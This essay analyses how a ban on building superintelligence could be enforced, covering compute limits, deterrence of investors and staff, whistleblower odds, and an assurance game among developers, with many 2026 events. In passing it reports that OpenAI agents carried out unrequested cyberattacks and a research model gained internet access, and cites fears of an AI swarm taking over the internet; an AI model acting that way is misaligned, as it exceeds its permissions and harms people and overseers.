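Control over chips becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. A 2024 study that Scher and colleagues cite estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability was falling about threefold a year. That figure may now be too low. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This is not a direct measure of computing needs, but if those were also falling twice as fast, they would drop ninefold a year.

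Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would require. Suppose training one would take 10^26 operations today. The table shows how long it would be before a developer could do that within the draft agreement's two limits.

| Yearly fall in computing needs | Until 10^24 operations are enough | Until 10^22 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, if a research ban slows progress | 11 years | 23 years |
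| 3-fold, the 2024 estimate | 4 years | 8 years |
| 9-fold, twice as fast | 2 years | 4 years |

Once training the system takes only 10^24 operations, someone could do it in two years on 16 unsupervised H100s. At 10^22 operations, it would take about a week on the same chips. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and think it would be wrong to try.

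The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods, which is much harder to monitor than data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview these people and check where they work, but a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI without anyone noticing. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate.

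Existing models pose a more immediate problem for the agreement. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running them would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. But by late 2026 AI was speeding up the leading companies' research, so a supervised data centre that trained nothing could still help someone design a superintelligence. Inspectors would have to examine what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than detecting a training run.

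This gives committed developers a reason to wait. Someone with a 1 percent chance of success today might study algorithms for five years and then try with a much better chance. Successionists can be patient because they do not need to live to see the result. A barrier that stops them now will keep stopping them only if governments strengthen it at least as fast as the technology improves.

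## Deterring the people a committed developer depends on

A committed founder needs other people not only to supply chips but also to put up the money, run the data centre and write the code. Many of them help for ordinary reasons, such as pay or interesting work, so a threat the founder would ignore may make them refuse. If enough of them refuse, the project fails even if the founder remains committed.

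### Why threats can work on a determined group's helpers

This idea is well developed in research on terrorism. AI developers are not terrorists, but a committed founder may also rely on helpers who are much less determined. In the early 2000s, official US security strategy held that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva list three common reasons for this view: terrorists are irrational, they want their goals so badly that they do not fear death, and nobody can find them to punish them.

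They reject the first reason because terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose methods that advance them. Some cooperate with people whose beliefs they oppose. Deterrence can work on people who reason imperfectly, as long as what they stand to gain or lose has enough influence on their decisions.

Strong motivation is a more serious obstacle, and their answer to it has two parts. First, a large attack needs financiers and suppliers as well as leaders. A financier may sympathise with the cause without wanting to go to prison for it, and owns property that a court can seize. Second, states can threaten the cause itself, which somebody who would die for it has a strong reason to protect.

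States often find terrorists when they spend enough on the search. They can also hurt a group without finding its members, for example by restricting its fundraising. An AI company is easier to find than a terrorist group because it has an office and a payroll, although a secret project might have neither.

Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines and had opened its main camp to foreign jihadists at Osama bin Laden's request. The Philippine army captured that camp in 2000, but the group kept fighting. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States threatened to list the group as a terrorist organisation and to withhold $30 million in aid from its region. In November 2002 the group promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and an allied network, and later gave the army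 intelligence. It cared more about self-rule than about al-Qaida's war, so it had something to lose by helping al-Qaida. This is only one case, and some of the evidence comes from governments that wanted the policy to look successful.

Trager and Zagorcheva accept that nobody can deter a highly motivated group whose aims are exactly opposed to the state's. Such a group may still hold off for a while to prepare a larger attack, which can fool the state into thinking deterrence has worked. A successionist founder who wants humanity replaced whatever the consequences would be in a similar position, and if they stopped work after a ban, they might only be waiting for better algorithms.

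### What investors, suppliers and staff could lose

A government could threaten most helpers with the loss of something they value more than one project. Deterring them hurts the founder more if they are hard to replace. As Trager and Zagorcheva point out, deterring particular individuals weakens a group only if few others could take their place.

| Helper | What they could lose | How easily the founder could replace them |
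|---|---|---|
| Investors | Their stake and any profit from it | Fairly easily, unless the project needs billions |
| Chip suppliers | Export licences and lawful sales | Hardly at all |
| Cloud providers, which rent out computing power | Other customers, or the data centre itself | With difficulty for a large training run |
| Insurers | Their licence to sell insurance | The founder could go without, if willing to break the law |
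| Ordinary staff | Their career, savings and freedom | Easily for common skills, slowly for rare ones |

Cancelling all shares in illegal AI projects may be enough to deter investors who only want money, even without the threat of a fine. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into such a project and sees a 20 percent chance that the stake will grow to $1 billion. The expected return is $200 million. If the investor also sees a 60 percent chance that the authorities will find the project and cancel its shares, the expected return falls to $80 million, less than the investor put in. Cancelling shares would not stop a rich sympathiser who treats the money as a gift, or a founder who can pay for everything alone.

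A cloud provider has even less reason to take part. If it earns $50 billion a year from lawful customers, a 2 percent chance of losing a year of that business costs it $1 billion on average. An illegal customer would have to offer more than $1 billion in profit to make the risk worthwhile. The provider also records who rents its chips and how heavily they use them, so it could not easily claim ignorance.

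Threats work best early, when helpers do not yet know whether the project will succeed. The planning for the September 2001 attacks took about five years and included raising money, getting visas and learning to fly. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that at the start of such a process, a milder punishment or a lower chance of being caught can be enough to deter people. Suppose an engineer will receive $10 million if an illegal AI project succeeds, and the authorities have a 50 percent chance of catching them. If the project has a 10 percent chance of success when they are asked to join, the job is worth $1 million on average, and a penalty above $2 million should deter them. Near the end, when the chance of success is 80 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $16 million. A law could therefore punish steps taken before a forbidden training run begins, such as buying unregistered chips or hiring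 staff.

The founder also takes a risk by asking for help. Suppose 2 percent of specialists would join an illegal project and 3 percent would report the offer. A founder who approaches specialists at random has a 40 percent chance of finding a recruit before being reported. If the project needs three recruits, the chance of finding them all before being reported is only about 6 percent. A careful founder would ask trusted friends instead, which improves the odds but leaves far fewer people to choose from.

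Deterrence also requires a promise not to punish people who refuse to help the developer, because they have no reason to refuse if they expect punishment anyway. A chip supplier that checks its customers properly should know that it won't be punished if one of them deceives it. Trager and Zagorcheva warn that using force against many groups at once gives them a reason to unite. They suggest instead threatening whichever group proves most dangerous, so that each tries to be less dangerous than the others. A regulator with few investigators could similarly concentrate on the company closest to breaking the law.

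### The chance that somebody reports the project

Helpers can do more than refuse, because any of them might tell the authorities. If each of n people has an independent chance q of reporting an illegal project, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The term (1 − q) is the chance that one person stays silent, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that everybody does.

| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | 1% chance | 3% chance |
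|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A project with 100 ordinary employees would therefore be hard to keep secret even if each had only a 3 percent chance of reporting it. Ten committed people, each with a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, would probably keep the secret. Replacing ten of the 100 ordinary employees with these people would barely help the founder, because the chance of a report would still be about 94 percent.

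The chance that someone reports a crime depends on how many people know enough to do so. A company might employ 1,000 people but tell only 20 of them what the system is for. If each of those 20 has an independent 3 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 46 percent. A ban based on the amount of computation makes this kind of secrecy harder, since anyone who can see the size of the training run knows that it is illegal.

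A tip also exposes a project only if the authorities act on it. If they follow up only one true tip in three, each member's 3 percent chance of reporting is in effect a 1 percent chance, and the chance of exposing a team of 100 falls from 95 to 63 percent. Working quickly also helps the founder, because someone with a 3 percent chance of reporting over a year has only about a 1 percent chance during a four-month project.

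The weakest assumption is that team members decide independently whether to report. Colleagues read the same news, hear the same speeches from the founder and see what happens to anyone who complains. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the whole team distrusts the government and nobody will report, and a 30 percent chance that each member is independently 10 percent likely to report. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 3 percent, but the chance that at least one of 100 people reports is now only 30 percent. Making the team ten times larger would hardly change that figure.

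People may also stay silent because each expects somebody else to speak. A reward for the first person to report, as in a fine-insured bounty, should help, because anyone who thinks a colleague is about to report has a reason to do so first.

### Who reports wrongdoing, and what happens to them

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined what makes people report wrongdoing. They randomly sampled cases since 1970 from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases came from 15 industries, and at least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. They used interviews and news reports to record what seemed to encourage each person to report and what seemed to discourage them. The table gives minimum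 figures because the evidence was often incomplete.

| Encouraged them to report | Cases | Held them back | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern | 87% | Social pressure | 47% |
| A grudge | 33% | Fear of retaliation | 43% |
| Money | 27% | Doubt that anyone would act | 40% |
| Protection or anonymity | 27% | Legal consequences | 17% |

Their fear of retaliation was reasonable. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered it, most often through harassment or unfair dismissal. Four of the 30 received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of about half of them.

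Whistleblowers have good reason to exaggerate their moral motives. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite a study of people who reported drug companies under a law that entitled them to 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. Even those people named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons.

If moral concern matters this much, a rich founder may struggle to buy silence. Someone who thinks a project could kill their children has a reason to refuse money that someone reporting for a bounty would take. But moral concern protects the project if the staff share the founder's beliefs, because they would see reporting it as betraying something good.

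The low figure for money does not show that rewards are ineffective, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker note that in experiments, rewards have made people more likely to report. The evidence conflicts on whether payment weakens moral motives, but they think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They recommend giving AI whistleblowers at least the share of the penalty that American financial regulators give, which is 10 to 30 percent, and perhaps more because the jobs they risk are so well paid. With a $1 million fine, a 20 percent reward would be $200,000, which would poorly compensate an engineer who earns $1 million a year and might never work in the industry again.

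They also recommend anonymous reporting, a ban on retaliation and enough staff to read the tips. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Critics complained that only 30 to 50 employees were sorting through the tips.

Every case in the sample involved somebody who spoke up, so the study cannot show how many people stay silent. But it gives reason to doubt the more optimistic figures in the table of reporting chances. In the cases where the wrongdoing was continuing and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, and most of the organisations had more than 10,000 employees. Either few people knew or many of those who knew kept quiet. A superintelligence project could be finished in much less than three years.

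### Doubts among AI company staff in 2026

Nobody knows how AI company staff would respond to a ban on superintelligence, but events in 2026 show that many do not share a founder's confidence. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years helping to train models there and at OpenAI. He was leaving the industry altogether and did not think private companies should make such decisions alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

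Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that many former colleagues are "terrified" by the risks of what they are building.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned from the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) adds that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak of sensitive information. Whether or not the allegation was true, other employees may have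 concluded that sharing information with outsiders could get them fired.

Other critics kept their jobs. Fortune names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, among the employees who endorsed the Sanders bill. Cerón Uribe thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Scholz, who was not speaking for Google, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

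The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, by the estimate used in the draft international agreement, so these five people make up 0.1 percent of the workforce. If only that share would report an illegal project, a team of 100 would have a 10 percent chance of being exposed. The true share is probably higher, because criticising an employer publicly under one's own name takes more courage than sending an anonymous tip about a crime. But people who dislike the race to superintelligence may not be willing to inform on their friends.

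### Whether departures leave a more committed team

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, accepts that staff have real reasons to stay, including access to nonpublic information. But he argues that safety work at these companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes gives way to releasing the next model. He offers his nonprofit LawZero, which is trying to build safer AI, as an alternative. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work that month.

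The obvious objection is that if the doubters leave, only the believers remain. Suppose a team of 100 includes 20 doubters, each with a 10 percent chance of reporting an illegal project, and 80 loyal members with a 0.5 percent chance each. The chance that somebody reports is about 92 percent. If loyal people replace the doubters before the project starts, the chance falls to 39 percent. Benton describes safety researchers who fear that if they left, less conscientious people would take their jobs.

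The objection is strong when departing staff are easy to replace. If their skills are rare, the project slows down, and losing 20 specialists may hurt it more than an informer would. Some of those who leave will also strengthen outside oversight, as Benton hopes to do at METR. Former employees can report what they saw before they left, but not a crime that begins afterwards. Most of the insiders in Beri and Baker's sample reported while they still worked for the organisation.

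Those who stay are not necessarily committed either. Bengio quotes Coxon describing an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accept that the race will happen and try to make their own part of it safe. Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon, stayed at Anthropic. People like this might well report a secret project once a law made it clear that they were no longer just taking part in an unavoidable race.

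The best advice for a worried employee may therefore depend on the law. Today, when building more powerful models is legal, resigning can slow a company down and draw attention to the danger. Under a ban with a well-run reporting office, the same employee might do more good by staying long enough to collect evidence. They would have to keep helping with work they think could kill everyone, which is a lot to ask.

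### What happens as AI does more of the research

Deterring the people a developer depends on becomes less effective if a frontier project needs fewer of them. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent's workday is not equivalent to a researcher's, so OpenAI could not necessarily do the same work with a quarter of its staff. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

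Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a similar change. It says that Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's systems as of May 2026. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the typical respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the latest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

If the fourfold estimate were right and applied to a whole project, 25 people could do the work of 100. If each person had a 3 percent chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one would do so would fall from 95 to 53 percent. Anthropic also describes a possible future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A founder who needed only ten colleagues could choose the most loyal people they knew, and the chance that any of them would report the project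 might fall to the 1 percent in the table.

AI is not yet close to replacing researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November, which show that agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models. OpenAI's September report found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Both companies say that people still choose the research directions. But a founder may be able to do that alone, so the remaining human work may not require a large team.

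Replacing staff with AI makes the founder more dependent on whoever supplies the computing power. The heaviest users at OpenAI run up $23,000 a day in bills for coding agents. Ten researchers spending that much every day would use about $84 million of computing in a year, not counting the training run. A cloud provider would almost certainly notice a customer of that size. Governments might therefore get less help from frightened employees and more from cloud companies with lawful businesses to protect.

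That help would also disappear if the founder already owned enough chips. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs, and AI agents may speed up the search for those algorithms. A small, loyal team with its own hardware would depend on few outsiders who could refuse to help or report it. Governments would then have to find the hardware themselves.

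## Convictions that depend on what rivals do

Some founders who could assemble a small, loyal team would still prefer that nobody built a superintelligence. They build only because they expect others to, and would have no reason to continue if every rival stopped for good. A successionist would still have a reason, and might feel it more strongly, because nobody else would be left to create humanity's successor.

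Expecting others to build also affects people who feel no duty to build. AI Impacts points out that if many people decide separately whether to use dangerous systems, and each believes the others will use enough of them to destroy humanity, refusing seems to save nobody. That removes an objection to building, but people still need a reason to build, such as money. Conditional conviction provides a reason, since a careful developer who finishes first might save everyone from a careless one.

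### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers with conditional convictions must each decide whether to build a superintelligence or stop, without knowing what the other will choose. The table shows how good each outcome is by one developer's own values.

| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 4 | 0 |
| Developer builds | 3 | 2 |

Some developers would most prefer that nobody build superintelligence. Their second choice is to build it alone, because they could take their time, though their system might still kill everyone. A race is worse, since both sides will cut corners. The worst outcome for them is to stop and leave superintelligence to a rival they trust less.

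If both developers stop, neither has a reason to build, because building would lower its own result from 4 to 3. But if both build, neither has a reason to stop, because stopping alone would lower its own result from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Two developers with identical values can end up in a race that neither wants, just because each expects the other to build.

If q is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is better when

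4q > 3q + 2(1 − q)

which is true when q is above two thirds. A developer who is 60 percent sure that the rival will stop therefore builds, even though they would much rather that both stopped.

Suppose the law imposes a guaranteed penalty of f on anyone who builds. Stopping is then better when q is above (2 − f)/3, so a penalty of 1 lowers the threshold from two thirds to one third. A penalty above 2 makes stopping the best choice whatever the rival does, because even a developer who is sure the rival will build would end up below 0 by building too.

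Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, calls the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone gains if everyone slows down but a company that pauses alone may fall behind. In a true prisoner's dilemma, however, each developer also prefers building alone to stopping together. If building alone were worth 5 in the table instead of 3, each developer would build even if they were certain that the other would stop, and no assurance about the rival could change that unless the penalty exceeded 1. A company that cares only about profit may well have these preferences, but someone with conditional conviction would rather have no superintelligence than win the race to build it.

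### Why a penalty works better when it binds everyone

A developer who sees only a 20 percent chance that the rival will stop gets 0.8 on average from stopping and 2.2 from building. A penalty of 1 on this developer alone reduces the payoff from building to 1.2, so they still build. If the same penalty also applies to the rival, the developer might raise their estimate of the rival's chance of stopping to 50 percent. Stopping is then worth 2 and building 1.5 after the penalty, so they stop. Applying the penalty to both developers changes the choice because it also weakens this developer's moral reason for building.

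A successionist might value the outcome at 10 if both they and a rival build, since two attempts are more likely to succeed than one, 9 if only they build, 6 if only the rival does, and 0 if both stop. Building is best for them whatever the rival does, and a penalty of 1 or even 3 doesn't change their choice. The next table shows the level a penalty must exceed to stop each kind of developer.

| Chance that the rival stops | Conditional conviction | Successionist |
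|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 4 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 100% | No penalty needed | 9 |

As the rival becomes more likely to stop, the developer with conditional conviction becomes easier to deter, while the successionist becomes harder to deter because the successor's existence depends more on what they do. These numbers are invented, but both trends follow from what each kind of developer wants.

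Only a fine above $2.1 billion would stop the developer in the earlier example, who would make $50 million from an illegal project and give up $1 billion to see it succeed. But if that developer's conviction is conditional and every rival has stopped, the $1 billion no longer counts, and a fine just above $100 million is enough.

This works less well with many rivals, because even one that carries on may be enough to justify building. If five rivals decide independently, each must be about 92 percent likely to stop for the chance that all five stop to reach two thirds. A penalty of 1 lowers the required likelihood for each to about 80 percent. If one of the five is a successionist who ignores the penalty, the chance that all five stop is zero, and the others will build too unless the penalty is above 2. Preventing that project would therefore remove the danger it poses and also give the other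 developers a reason to stop.

Promises help only a little. A developer who intends to build whatever happens still does better if the rival stops (3 instead of 2), so they have good reason to promise to stop too. The rival therefore needs some way to check the promise.

### What company leaders have said about slowing down

Many people at the leading companies describe a situation much like the one in the game. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leo Gao,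 a researcher at OpenAI, commented that no actor was willing to stop alone and that survival required coordination.

The statement is good evidence that conditional conviction is common, or at least respectable to express. But its signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, and signing was fairly safe for employees whose bosses had also signed.

Amodei's position changed during the year. In January, he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He said the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that somebody would use it. If companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to enforce a halt on them. In terms of the game, he put the chance that the rival stops close to zero. With the payoffs in the first table, anyone who believes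 that should build.

Amodei may have been too sure that no government could enforce a halt. In the same essay he criticises people who treat a conceptual argument for AI catastrophe as proof of it, but his own prediction was just as untested. Training needs so many chips that inspectors could look for them. And if company leaders say that a halt is impossible, their rivals have more reason to expect them to keep building.

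By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted the government to require safety tests for frontier models, as it does for aircraft, and to have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. AI had begun to accelerate its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, whereas in 2023 researchers would not have known what to do with the time.

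The September plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but made no such commitment on the other two. Someone with conditional conviction would behave this way, since the first step makes promises easier to check and the other two are worth taking only if others take them too.

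Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied the same day that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post. Musk replied "Dario is right", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first depends on rivals. If China abandoned its frontier projects, Amodei would still have two reasons to build, though he could build more slowly. His conviction therefore seems to depend only partly on what rivals do. A rule that bound everyone might persuade him to accept a much slower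 pace, but he would probably oppose a permanent ban. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he does not say what evidence would convince it.

Musk has given a reason that depends more purely on what others do. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He registered his company xAI the same month. That July he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, describes him less kindly, as a man alarmed by the danger who then set out to build the technology himself and "control as much of it as he could". Both accounts fit his actions, since he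 could have founded xAI because he believed a pause was impossible or because he wanted to win.

### The pauses of 2026 and the antitrust suit

OpenAI twice stopped some of its work in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic also paused some work, and Scribner reports that both companies resumed once they had added safeguards.

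So companies can sometimes pause despite competition. But a company can stop for 11 days without losing its place in the race, and after an embarrassing incident it may have needed the time anyway. Each company was responding to its own safety problems, and neither offered to extend its pause if the others stopped too. The pauses show that these companies will make a small sacrifice for safety, but they are weak evidence of what the companies would do if their rivals stopped competing.

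A joint slowdown has a legal problem that a company pausing alone does not. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX). As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they claim that the companies' leaders broke antitrust law on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to each company slowing down by itself, but they say the companies may not agree to do it together.

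In the game, such a suit lowers each developer's payoff from the best outcome, in which both stop. If it lowers that payoff by 0.5, from 4 to 3.5, a developer must be 80 percent sure that the rival will stop before stopping is worthwhile. If it lowers the payoff by 1, stopping is never better than building, even for a developer who is certain that the rival will stop. A law meant to protect customers could therefore keep developers racing when they would rather stop.

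Legislation would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey a statute are not making a deal with each other. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

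President Trump rejected the calls for regulation too. On September 29 he and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits might help rivals check on one another, but a voluntary accord that encourages everyone to press ahead gives none of them a reason to expect the others to stop.

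In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline, and one later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. An order like this can make one company safer, but it leaves rivals unrestricted, so it doesn't weaken the argument that somebody else will build the technology if that company doesn't.

### When "others would do it anyway" is an excuse

Sceptics suspect that founders would keep making the argument about rivals even if the rivals stopped. A founder might say today that a local competitor will build superintelligence if they don't. If the United States banned it, the founder could point to China. If China signed a treaty, they could point to secret laboratories, since nobody can prove that there are none. The founder's conviction would sound conditional at every stage, but no real event would ever make them stop.

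The timing of Amodei's proposal encouraged such suspicions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for restraint. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf writes that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also doubts that embedded evaluators will achieve much, because they lack the power to threaten serious penalties that bank supervisors, Amodei's comparison, have. Goertzel, who thinks the warnings of extinction are badly mistaken, attributes the call for a slowdown partly to self-deception.

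In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic pushes other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that others copy, and concedes that this works best if Anthropic leads and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz's criticism applies even if Amodei is entirely sincere, because a company that builds AI out of fear of its rivals also gives other companies reason to fear it.

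The size of Anthropic's own sacrifice has drawn the most ridicule. In November it promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones. Over six generations of models, these waits would total only 84 days. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a closer comparison.

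Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of such delays. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for all frontier companies would delay it by about two months. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All these estimates are very uncertain.

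The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is consistent with conditional conviction, because a developer with that conviction should do little alone and support much stronger limits on everyone, as Amodei has done. But a developer who wants to look responsible and doesn't expect the law to pass should do the same. Investors did not seem to regard the voluntary measures as expensive. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may also have expected new rules to hurt Anthropic's competitors more.

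Better evidence would come from situations in which the two kinds of developer have to behave differently.

| What happens | Someone with conditional conviction | Someone using it as an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors confirm that the rival they named has stopped | Stops too | Names another rival |
| A law that might really pass would cost their company its lead | Supports it | Works to weaken or delay it |
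| A ban takes effect in every country able to build | Obeys it and reports violations | Seeks an exemption or continues in secret |

The second row is the most useful now because its test doesn't require a rival to stop first. The rule must take away the company's lead, since a leader could gain from a rule that froze every company where it stood. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier might pass this test, because it would mainly affect whoever was ahead. A company with a two-month lead could lose much of it during a 90-day wait. Amodei's support for such a law therefore counts somewhat in his favour. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it has not. However, according to the September essay, coordinated pacing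 would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would appeal to both sincere and insincere leaders. The test will be harder if a bill comes close to passing while Anthropic is still ahead.

A developer could also commit in advance by publishing a list of the rivals whose work justifies its own and promising to stop within a week if independent inspectors confirm that all of them have stopped. The promise would not restrict the developer while any listed rival kept building, so someone with conditional conviction would have little reason to refuse. Someone who needed the excuse would want to be able to add rivals to the list later. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a roughly similar promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. But OpenAI decides for itself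 whether a rival qualifies, which gives it wide discretion to keep competing.

A sincere developer can fail these tests too. They may name another rival because one exists, or oppose a law because it would bind only their own country and leave a more reckless government free to build. Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, would still resume development slowly if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. The excuse becomes easier to recognise as the remaining rivals become fewer and weaker. For example, a founder who says they must race against a laboratory with a tenth of their computing power is probably not motivated by fear of losing.

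If a founder cites rivals only as an excuse, a ban's effect depends on the founder's real motive. A founder who talks about China but mainly wants to get rich will respond to a large enough fine. A universal ban may make it harder to deter someone who wants to be remembered for creating superintelligence, because nobody else would be competing for the honour.
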